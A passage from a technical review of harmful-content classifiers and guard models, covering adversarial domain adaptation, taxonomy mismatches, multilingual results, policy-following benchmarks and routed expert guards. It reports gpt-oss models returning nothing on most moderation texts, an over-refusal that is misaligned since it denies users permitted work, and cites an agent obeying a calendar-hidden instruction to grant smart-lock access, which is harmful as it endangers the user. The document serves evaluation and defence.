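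Hate doesn't fit the pattern, because OpenAI's model had the higher score on all four hate datasets, including Jigsaw's. It may have been better at detecting hate, or definitions of hate may vary less between datasets than definitions of toxicity do. Its training data also included about half of Jigsaw's training set, which may have helped on Jigsaw's dataset. Because the two systems differ in design and training data as well as taxonomy, the comparison can't show how much of any gap comes from the labels. Measuring that would require training the same model twice on the same texts, once with each taxonomy's labels.

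### How domain adversarial training works

To make better use of public data, Markov and colleagues tried to train a model that represents public and production texts in the same way. Their method, Wasserstein distance guided domain adversarial training, needs labels only for the public texts. It has three components:

- The **feature extractor**, f_z, is a transformer that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers.
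- The **classification head**, f_c, predicts the harm categories from that vector.
- The **domain critic**, f_d, turns the vector into a single number and tries to give public and production texts different numbers on average.

The critic's loss is the gap between the two averages:

L_d = | mean of f_d(f_z(*x*)) over public texts − mean of f_d(f_z(*x*)) over production texts |

Training alternates between two opposed adjustments. The critic changes its weights to make the gap as large as possible. The extractor and the classification head then change theirs to reduce the ordinary classification loss, L_c, together with the gap:

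minimise over f_z and f_c: L_c + λ × (maximum over f_d of L_d)

The constant λ, which OpenAI set at 0.01, controls the weight given to the gap. If the critic can tell the sources apart by length, for example, the extractor can reduce the gap by leaving length out of its vectors.

Without a further restriction, the critic could widen the gap by multiplying all its outputs by 1,000, without finding any new difference. OpenAI therefore clipped every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01. This limits how steeply the critic's output can change as the vector changes, a condition called a Lipschitz constraint. The largest gap then roughly tracks the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the vectors from one source would have to move to coincide with those from the other.

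Suppose each vector has only one number. Three public texts lie at 1, 2 and 3, and three production texts at 6, 7 and 8, so the Wasserstein distance is 5. A critic that multiplies by at most 0.01 can produce a gap of at most 0.05. If the extractor moves the production texts to 2, 3 and 4, the distance falls to 1 and the largest gap to 0.01.

Older versions of the method used a classifier that predicted each text's source. Once such a classifier separates the sources easily, small changes to the vectors barely affect its output, so the extractor gets little training signal. The Wasserstein distance still falls when the extractor moves the vectors from different sources slightly closer together. Markov and colleagues report that training was more stable with this distance.

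### What it achieved

The experiment used about 90,000 labelled public texts and 100,000 unlabelled production texts. Later versions added 69,000 synthetic texts and then 60,000 labelled production texts. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three training runs, for the smallest and largest training sets:

| Category | Public data | Public data, adversarial | All data | All data, adversarial |
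|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

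Adversarial training improved the scores for every category when only public data was used, and the self-harm score more than quadrupled. With labelled production data, the self-harm score rose by only 0.011 and the scores for hate, violence and sexual content fell slightly, though the score for extremely graphic violence still rose by 0.090.

The gains shrank because thousands of labelled production prompts had already taught the model what harm looks like in production text, so the tweets added less. But the method still penalises the gap between the two sources, so the extractor may have to discard features that are useful on production traffic but rare in public data. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not learn one representation that worked very well for both sources.

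Different base rates make this conflict unavoidable if the match is perfect. Suppose 20% of public texts are hateful but only 0.2% of production texts are. If the two sets of vectors were indistinguishable, the classifier would flag the same share *r* of each. Its error rate would be at least |*r* − 0.2| on public texts and at least |*r* − 0.002| on production texts. For any *r*, these add up to at least 0.198. OpenAI's small λ encourages a much looser match, so the resulting error should be smaller, but it still pushes the classifier toward equal flag rates.

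The method also can't correct wrong labels, because the critic isn't given any labels. If a public dataset marks critical quotations of hate as hateful, a closer match between the sources carries that mistake over to production traffic.

Some of the small differences may be due to chance, since Markov and colleagues don't report the spread across the three runs. The increases of 0.2 or more in self-harm, graphic violence and hateful threats are less likely to be. Other researchers have since applied adversarial training to hate speech. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* mentions one such system, MultiFOLD, which combines adversarial training with a curriculum that controls the order of the training examples.

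### Training on one taxonomy and testing on another

Developers can combine datasets with different taxonomies by translating their labels into a common list. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) did this for nine safety datasets, merging categories that overlapped or often appeared together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Direct translation introduced mismatches, so the researchers relabelled the whole collection. Three language models labelled each conversation, and annotators handled cases where the models disagreed.

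The mismatches are easy to produce. When *SalamahBench* converted an older dataset to the MLCommons categories, it first kept only each prompt's highest-scoring label and turned every "insult" label into hate speech. An insult such as "Nobody can stand you, Sam" would have been labelled hate speech, even though it attacks no group. People later checked the categories.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids a common list of categories by turning every label into a yes-or-no question. Its 3-billion-parameter model receives a text and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and returns a score. Each dataset keeps its own definitions because its labels apply only to its own questions. The model learned from about 54 million examples, including pairs in which the same text gets "yes" for one question and "no" for another.

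The "no" answers can be wrong for texts with several harms. If a text contains both hate and a threat but an annotator marked it only as hate, the procedure may pair it with a question about threats and record "no". The researchers used another language model to filter out examples whose labels looked wrong in any category, which should remove some of these errors.

They then tested the model under a taxonomy designed separately from the one they had used to generate training data:

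| | Training taxonomy | Test taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level categories | 11 | 12 |
| Lowest-level categories | 73 | 52 |
| Hate and harassment | 15 categories | 4 categories |
| Sexual content | Divided by explicitness | Divided by consent |

No lowest-level category in one taxonomy corresponds exactly to a category in the other. The test texts come in pairs. For the question about physical violence, one text describes violence and the other a kidnapping. Both are harmful, so a model that only detects harm in general will answer "yes" to both.

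Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before answering. Llama Guard 4, an older design, can do poorly when taxonomies don't match. It scored 97.8% on the promotion of suicide, which is close to one of its own categories, but 0% on health harm, a broader category that includes the promotion of suicide.

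The researchers also measured each stage of training on a validation set:

| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public datasets | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets and generated pairs | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The rise in F1 from 0% to 61.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "yes" would score about 77%. The untrained model answered "no" every time and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers must be "yes". Training on public datasets alone therefore produced a model that answered "yes" too rarely and missed more than half of the violations under the new definitions. The generated pairs corrected this but slightly lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0, a conventional safety benchmark, from 88.5% to 87.1%. Averaging the weights of several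 versions of the model raised it to 88.0%.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to apply new definitions, but the conditions were favourable. Language models wrote and checked the test texts, and the researchers designed the categories so that each text fits exactly one at the lowest level, while real posts are often harder to categorise. *UniGuard* (2026) found a narrower benefit from training on written policies. Its score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on the benchmark that had supplied the policies, but hardly rose on two others with different formats.

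### Results across languages

Datasets in different languages usually use different labels. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent. Some had three levels of hate, some had only "offensive" and "not offensive", and others had a dozen hazards. Several Swahili datasets contain many of the same tweets, relabelled under new schemes. Onuoha and colleagues suggest comparing those labels to see how much a judgement of harm depends on the taxonomy.

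The audit found no texts about self-harm or sexual content that were originally written in Hausa or Swahili. For self-harm in Hausa, it found no translated examples either. A classifier can't learn local euphemisms from translated English, and without local texts developers can't measure how many it misses.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained Llama 3 separately on hate-speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. They also trained one model on all the languages together, and others on clusters of languages that had transferred well to each other. The table shows the macro-F1 for five of the languages:

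| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |

Training on all the languages together raised scores for the European languages but lowered them considerably for several others. Unequal amounts of data don't fully explain the losses, because Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15 when every language contributed 2,000 texts. Training on clusters of languages avoided these losses and scored an average of 2.9 points higher than training on one language. However, the researchers chose the clusters using scores on the same test sets, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

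A model trained on English scored 78 on French, compared with 94 for one trained on French. Besides language, this gap may reflect differences in the two datasets' topics and in how annotators applied the definition of hate.

All these scores are for hate alone. *SalamahBench* gives results by category for guard models that judged chatbot responses to Arabic prompts. Two experts labelled 1,440 responses, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows the share of unsafe responses that each guard caught:

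| Category | Unsafe responses | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 60 | 83.3% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60 | 91.7% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| Hate | 42 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Sexual content | 45 | 88.9% | 31.1% | 8.9% |
| All categories | 610 | 89.0% | 23.4% | 6.7% |

PolyGuard's overall accuracy was 59.0%, barely better than the 57.6% from labelling every response safe. A majority vote of the three guards caught only 28.5% of unsafe responses, because the two weak guards usually outvoted the strong one. The choice of guard also changed how chatbots ranked, with Qwen3Guard rating Karnak the least safe of three Arabic models and PolyGuard rating it the safest.

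The comparison probably makes Qwen3Guard look better than it is. The researchers chose about half the responses from those that at least one of the three guards had flagged, and Qwen3Guard flagged far more than the others. The sample therefore contains fewer unsafe responses that Qwen3Guard missed, whether or not another guard caught them, than ones it caught. Its recall also counts responses that it labelled "controversial". About 98% of the responses were in standard Arabic, so the test provides little evidence of how well the guards work on dialects.

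Arabic itself doesn't seem to be PolyGuard's main problem. On the two multilingual benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues used, PolyGuard had an F1 of 88.5% on Arabic responses, so its recall was at least 79%. PolyGuard's developers also made one of those benchmarks, and they drew its texts from the same source as the model's training data. Someone who relied on that F1 could badly overestimate how much harmful text the model would catch in another Arabic collection.

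Shieldstral's F1 for user prompts was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian, but for chatbot responses it was higher in Indonesian (94.1%) than in English. Only about 5% of the texts OpenAI used to train its 2022 model were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the model on those languages.

### Labelled target data or adaptation

OpenAI's experiment allows a direct comparison between labelling texts from the target source and adapting the model without them. These are the averages of the eight categories' AUPRC figures:

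| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Public, synthetic and labelled production | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For a classifier trained on public and synthetic data, adversarial training raised the score by about 0.08, while adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it by about 0.26. The classifier can also learn the platform's own definitions from the labels, which it can't do through adaptation. Bokaei and colleagues' results suggest that labelled data from the target setting is also valuable when the dataset is small. Training on about 2,000 Persian texts produced a better Persian classifier than training on the combined data from all 14 languages, which included those texts.

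However, somebody has to read 60,000 texts to label them, whereas unlabelled traffic takes little effort to collect. OpenAI didn't try smaller numbers of labels, so it is unclear how many would have matched the gain from adaptation. Adaptation is most useful at the start of a project, when a better model also helps active learning find the rare examples worth labelling. As labels accumulate, a developer should check each category separately and keep adversarial training only where it still helps. OpenAI would then have used it for graphic violence but not for hate, and this split may require two models.

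Public data needs the same check. Markov and colleagues warn that academic datasets can help a model at first but make it worse once it has enough properly labelled examples.

When no labelled texts exist, as with self-harm in Hausa, adaptation or translation may be the only way to start. The developer still needs some local examples for testing, because a smaller gap between the sources doesn't show that the classifier labels texts correctly. With 50 randomly chosen self-harm texts, labelled by people who know the language, the developer could estimate recall to within about 14 percentage points.

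## Tests of co-occurring harms and changing rules

Even a classifier trained on local examples goes out of date when the platform changes its rules. Suppose a chess forum that used to remove all insults now allows them between players, except for insults about nationality. "Sam, you play like a broken clock" would no longer be a violation. A classifier with fixed outputs would need new labels and retraining, while a policy-reading model only needs the new wording. Researchers have tested whether such models follow new wording and whether they find every violation when a text contains several.

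### How a policy-reading model works

A conventional classifier never sees the written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it sees labelled texts during training and has to infer the policy from what the harmful ones have in common. A policy-reading model receives the policy together with each text. On the chess forum, it would work like this:

1. The developer writes the rule "Insults between players are allowed, but insults about nationality are not" and sends it to the model with each post.
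2. The model writes out its reasoning about whether the post contains an insult and what the insult targets.
3. It returns "no violation" for the remark about the broken clock and "violation" for "Sam, you cheat like all Northlanders."
4. If a decision looks wrong, the developer can read the reasoning, reword the rule and try again without changing the model.

Llama Guard was an early step towards this design. Developers could edit the category descriptions in its prompt, but Meta trained each version on a particular taxonomy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the first version used a list of six categories and Llama Guard 3 used the MLCommons hazards.

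OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding policy judgements that matched those of human experts.

The company recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subjects too nuanced for a small classifier, and for developers who have too few examples to train one. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

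Writing out the reasoning also takes time and computing power. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, and Safety Reasoner then reviews only the texts they flag. Any harmful text the classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful texts and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even with this filter, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

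A system can also follow rule changes through examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system whose operator updates a library of cases without changing the models or the prompt. With this approach, the chess forum would have to find and correct every stored case that the new rule affects.

### Training models to follow unfamiliar rules

A model given a new policy in its prompt can still judge texts by the definitions it learned in training. Developers have tried to prevent this by training on many different policies. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, an 8-billion-parameter model from the gaming platform Roblox. Its developers kept each training dataset's own categories and definitions instead of converting them to a common list. On a test of 2,872 examples labelled under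 Roblox's rules, which cover matters such as asking for donations, the model had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

Most of the model's advantage came from training on Roblox's categories, although the researchers present this as robustness without task-specific tuning. About 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples were synthetic, produced by a pipeline that started from a policy document listing all the safety categories. When the researchers trained the model without these examples, its F1 on the Roblox test fell to 20.3%. Results on datasets that it had not trained on were mixed. It scored highest of seven systems on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts (79.1%), and lowest on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset (70.3%).

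*SingGuard* trains a model on the same text under different rules. It widens a rule, narrows it or adds an exception, then relabels the text to match. If "Sam, you play like a broken clock" appears once under a rule against all insults and once under a rule that allows them between players, a model that ignores the rules must get one wrong. In tests with changing rules, SingGuard was right 74.2% of the time when it reasoned before answering, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

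Accuracy on individual decisions can overstate how well a guard adapts to changes in policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, pairs each image with two policies that require opposite decisions and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A guard that ignored the policy would get half of the individual decisions right but none of the pairs. On a test made up entirely of such pairs, a guard with 74% accuracy on individual decisions could have anywhere from 48% to 74% of the pairs right.

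Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, applied the same idea to records of what AI agents do, under policies with 1 to 100 rules. Some of their training examples change the rule and others change the agent's action. The model must list every rule that the agent broke, and its training reward depends on how complete the list is. Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 5. Apart from a small deduction for long answers, the rewards would be:

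| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rules 2 and 5 | 1.00 |
| Rules 5 and 2, in the wrong order | 0.88 |
| Rules 2, 5 and 7 | 0.50 |
| Rule 2 only | 0.33 |
| Rule 7 only | −0.50 |

The model loses more reward for leaving out a second violation than for adding a false one, which should encourage it to look for co-occurring harms. A reward based only on detecting a violation would be the same for all five answers.

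The results show how little of this ability carries over between tests. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no decisions on the AdaGuard team's own test, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, a test of rules for conversations from the developers of a rival guard called DynaGuard:

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 4B | **89.3%** | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard 4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
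| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | **80.1%** |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

About half the examples in each test contain a violation, so a program that always gave the same answer would score around 50%. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, did little better than that. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on its own developers' test. Their skill at following the kinds of rules they were trained on transferred only partly to other rules and other kinds of text.

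### Getting every label right

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which each model received several policies at once. A text counted as correct only if the model's label was right under every policy. The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets:

| Model | Every policy label right | OpenAI's 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
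|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | **52.2%** | 82.8% | **81.3%** |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | **82.9%** | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | **82.9%** | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Even the best of these models made at least one mistake on more than half the texts, but exact match is a strict measure. If errors were independent, an exact-match score of 46.3% would correspond to about 82% accuracy per policy with four policies, or 91% with eight. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

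Additional training in applying policies raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by almost 14 percentage points. OpenAI calls it surprising that its small models beat gpt-5-thinking, but the 20b model led by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of test texts or a margin of error. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than both small models.

Results are less favourable on an outside test, *SafePro* (2026), which contains unsafe instructions for AI agents that do professional work. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was only 50.5% accurate, even with a policy that matched the test's own criteria. Qwen3Guard was 10.9% accurate with its built-in policy. The gap suggests that a suitable policy helps a great deal, although the models also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering.

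Real rulebooks are even harder to apply because their rules depend on each other. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a guard model can check each rule separately, for example "Do not post a member's address." The second level adds exceptions, such as "Organisers may post the address of a public event," and conditions, such as "If children are attending, the organiser must also ask their parents." The third rewrites everything in invented terms that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on what it has already learned about harm.

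GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, identified the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. The policies average about 20 rules each, so 54.0% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per rule if errors were independent. Adding exceptions and conditions may also lengthen the policies, which lowers exact-match scores even if the model understands the dependencies. Ordinary rule changes are probably less difficult than the drop to 12.9% suggests, because platforms seldom invent a whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues describe the invented terms as a diagnostic device.

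The wording of a policy also affects the results. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared policies of different lengths on posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A low score on a rule-following test can therefore result from a vague policy as well as a weak model.

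A model can also detect a violation but name the wrong rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) scores detection and rule identification separately, using 41 policy labels for part of the test. The distinction matters when different violations lead to different penalties, or when the platform has to tell users which rule they broke.

### How GMP tests for co-occurring harms

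Most of these tests mix co-occurring violations with other difficulties. The GMP benchmark, which Dong and colleagues published in March 2026, has a separate part for them. It contains 1,400 texts, 980 of them violating, and 81% of the violating texts have more than one label. The researchers built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They collected texts from public datasets and removed damaged and duplicate ones.
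2. Grok-3, a language model from xAI, merged simple texts on related topics into longer ones with several violations. People reviewed 10% of the merged texts.
3. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled every text. The researchers rated a text as easy if all three agreed, medium if two agreed and hard if all three differed, in which case a human expert decided.
4. They drew a sample with 30% safe texts, 20% easy violations, 20% medium ones and 30% hard ones.

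More than 20 models then assigned any number of 12 labels to each text. These are some of the results:

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The gap between the two columns comes from the uneven number of examples. "Insult" applies to 575 texts, while "drug abuse" applies to only 34. Micro-F1 is in fact a weighted average of the F1 scores for each category:

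micro-F1 = w₁ × F1₁ + … + w₁₂ × F1₁₂

where each weight *w* is the category's share of all true and predicted labels taken together. In macro-F1, every weight is 1 ÷ 12. The five rarest categories supply only 10.5% of the true labels but 42% of the macro-F1 score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro received a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of 0.54, a gap large enough that it must have done very badly in some rare categories. For example, if it used each label about as often as the label truly applied, an F1 of 0.87 in the seven most common categories and 0.08 in the five rarest would give these scores, though other patterns would fit too. Each of those five categories has only 34 to 44 true examples, so a handful of decisions can noticeably change its F1.

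Dong and colleagues conclude that models flag the dominant violation and miss rare ones that occur alongside it. Their scores don't show whether models miss these violations because they are rare or because they occur with another violation. A model that misses references to drug abuse might miss them just as often in a text with no other violation. The researchers could test this by comparing the model's recall for the same sentences alone and alongside another violation. If the model detects the threat in "Watch your back, Sam" on its own but misses it after "Northlanders are all thieves," the added violation caused the miss.

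They also report coverage, the average share of a violating text's true labels that the model finds. DeepSeek-v3.1 reached 0.86. But the average includes texts with only one label, and it doesn't fall when a model adds labels that don't apply.

### How GMP's design affects the scores

Texts made by merging two people's remarks with a language model may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. A merged text can have a noticeable break between the violations, whereas a real insult may express contempt for someone's religion and gender in a single phrase.

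The three models that labelled the texts were also tested, as was Grok-3. This favours the three labellers on the easy texts, where the correct answer is by definition the one they all gave. They probably gain some advantage on the medium texts too. The advantage doesn't seem decisive, since GLM-4.5 took no part in the labelling and matched the best of them. But if all three labellers miss the same thing, a model that catches it is scored as wrong.

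Models may appear to miss some labels because of how those labels are defined. The instructions define an insult as one that does not target a protected trait, such as religion or disability. But in a worked example from the same paper, a remark that mocks someone's weight and disability gets the "insult" label and two others. A model that strictly followed the written definition could leave out "insult" and lose points for missing a co-occurring harm.

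The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and several had newer versions by the time GMP appeared. The scores are therefore better evidence of the problem of rare categories than of what current systems can do.

Dong and colleagues excluded two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the results because the models often refused to answer, usually by returning nothing. The larger model did this on 58% of the co-occurring-harm texts and the smaller one on 92%. A model trained to avoid harmful subjects can make a poor moderator, because moderators have to read harmful texts. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on these two general models, and its extra training may have removed the problem.

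### GMP's changing rules

The other part of GMP has 2,000 texts, which models judge under four sets of rules. Anything that the rules don't forbid is allowed. The table gives F1 for the yes-or-no decision:

| Setting | Forbidden | DeepSeek-v3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News livestream | Hate about nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by class; immoral behaviour | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
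| Esports chat | Hate about sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination over disability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Shopping reviews | Insults; immoral behaviour; hate about nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Coding forum | Prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance; all hate | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores to safety training, which they think makes models react to offensive words even where the rules permit them, as with ordinary trash talk in esports. They cite GPT-4.1's precision, which was 0.72 for shopping reviews but only 0.51 for esports chat.

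That drop may simply reflect that fewer texts break the esports rules, which forbid much less than the shopping rules. Precision depends on how many texts break the rules. Judging by the label counts, at least 30% of the texts break the shopping rules, and at most about 25% break the esports rules. If 40% of texts broke one set and 20% broke the other, a model with the same recall and false-positive rate under both would have a precision of 0.72 under the first and 0.49 under the second. GPT-4.1 could therefore have produced its figures while following both sets of rules equally well.

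A better test of the explanation would use texts that are forbidden in one setting and allowed in another and count how often the model changes its answer. The paper does include individual cases of the failure. In one, GPT-4o mini flagged an insult in the news setting and gave the incorrect reason that the rules didn't permit it.

The coding forum also fits the explanation poorly. In a follow-up experiment, six of the models were tested, and all did worse on the coding forum than in esports chat when the prompt contained no worked examples. The coding rules forbid prejudice about nationality but permit other insults about it, so the model has to distinguish between prejudice, insult and hate. The rules in the paper's worked examples are pairs of terms, such as "hate" and "nationality", with no definitions.

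Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 for the coding forum by 0.073, more than in any other setting. The examples barely changed the results for co-occurring harms, where the prompt already defined the categories. Both results suggest that unclear terms were part of the difficulty.

### Whether reasoning helps

Developers of policy-reading models generally expect reasoning to help, especially with complicated rules. Dong and colleagues conclude the opposite and recommend switching it off for moderation based on rules. They tested two models both ways:

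| Model | Co-occurring harms, micro-F1 | Co-occurring harms, macro-F1 | Changing rules, average F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1, no reasoning | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, reasoning | 0.68 | 0.47 | **0.65** | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 11.2 |

Reasoning lowered both DeepSeek's and GLM's scores in the tests of co-occurring harms. But in the tests of changing rules, it raised DeepSeek's score by 0.05 and lowered GLM's by 0.02, so the results don't show that reasoning generally hurts rule-following.

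Even the drop for co-occurring harms may be partly due to the labelling, because DeepSeek-v3.1 helped to produce the labels. If it did so without reasoning, the labels would be biased towards its answers in that mode. This might explain why DeepSeek lost 0.15 in micro-F1 while GLM, which had no part in the labelling, lost only 0.05.

Including written explanations in the training data also has mixed effects. When Nandwana and colleagues removed the explanations from Roblox Guard's training examples, its F1 fell from 85.7% to 81.8% on HarmBench but rose from 79.6% to 82.3% on the Roblox test. They suspect that explanations help less when violations are straightforward.

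*SingGuard* has a mode that reasons only when needed. The model first answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the system calculates its confidence from the probabilities of the two words:

confidence = p(chosen answer) ÷ (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the confidence is above a set threshold, the system stops there. Otherwise the model checks the text against each rule before giving a final answer. This saves time on easy texts, but a mistake made with high confidence is never checked against the rules. Rule changes could cause such mistakes, for example if a model still labels all insults as violations with high confidence after the forum has started to allow them. When the system stops early, it also returns no category, so it can't report two harms in the same text.

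### Specialised guards for different harms

A developer can divide the work of recognising harms among several models instead of using one model for all of them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* tests this on GuardZoo, its collection of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets. Matching similar labels, such as WildGuard's "violence and physical harm" and BeaverTails' "violence, aiding and abetting", produced 19 categories, and merging those that often appeared together left 15.

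The three language models that relabelled the collection disagreed on the verdict or the categories for 38% of the conversations, and human annotators settled those cases. In the finished collection, 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category.

GuardZoo merges hate speech, discrimination and harassment into one category because they often occur together. This makes the labels more consistent but hides some of the overlap. "Northlanders are all thieves, and nobody can stand you, Sam" gets one label in GuardZoo but would get two under OpenAI's taxonomy, so GuardZoo can't be used to test whether a guard detects both harms.

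In other cases, a single act can receive several labels. In one example, an AI agent obeys an instruction hidden in a calendar entry and gives someone permanent access to a smart lock. GuardZoo labels this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. The 35% therefore includes cases where the definitions overlap as well as cases with distinct harms.

The researchers' system, RouteGuard, has a router and five small expert models. The experts cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. It handles each conversation in three steps:

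1. The router names every domain that might be relevant, or none if the conversation looks safe.
2. Each expert in those domains lists the categories it finds, or answers "none".
3. The system combines the lists.

A text that promotes both self-harm and hatred would go to two experts, so neither has to choose between the harms. But if the router selects only one domain, the other expert never receives the text.

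The table shows the micro-F1 for naming the right categories in unsafe conversations. The familiar sources supplied the training data, and the new ones are ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 dataset, which the researchers kept out of training:

| System | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, fine-tuned | 71.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 70.4% | 46.4% |
| RouteGuard 4B | 71.9% | **53.1%** |
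| RouteGuard 8B | **72.2%** | 53.0% |

On familiar sources, routing gained less than half a percentage point over the best single guard, too little to justify the extra complexity. Training on GuardZoo's labels had a far larger effect, raising Qwen3Guard 8B from 37.5% to 71.8%. On new sources, RouteGuard was almost 7 points ahead of the best single guard. Its F1 for telling safe text from unsafe text on those sources was almost the same as Llama Guard's (66.3% against 66.1%), so the benefit was in identifying the type of harm.

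Specialisation also improved detection of some harms more than others. The smallest expert for agent safety had a macro-F1 of 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for a single guard of the same size. In the social domain, which includes hate, harassment and sexual content, the smallest expert was slightly ahead (70.7% against 68.9%). Among 8-billion-parameter models, the single guard was better in this domain (74.2% against 71.8%). A platform concerned mainly with hate and harassment therefore has less reason to use specialists than a company that supervises AI agents.

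RouteGuard's clearest practical advantage appears when developers add a new kind of harm. They train one new expert and update the router, leaving the other experts unchanged. When the researchers added the five domains one after another, RouteGuard kept its accuracy in naming categories better than single guards fine-tuned on each new domain in turn. However, the researchers updated the router with a 20% sample of data from all the domains, while the single guards apparently trained only on the newest one. Giving the single guards the same sample of older data would show how much of the advantage comes from the separate experts and how much from retraining on that data.

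## What deployed systems show

A platform has to turn a classifier's scores into decisions about posts and accounts. The rules it uses can change the number of mistakes as much as the choice of model does.

### From several scores to one action

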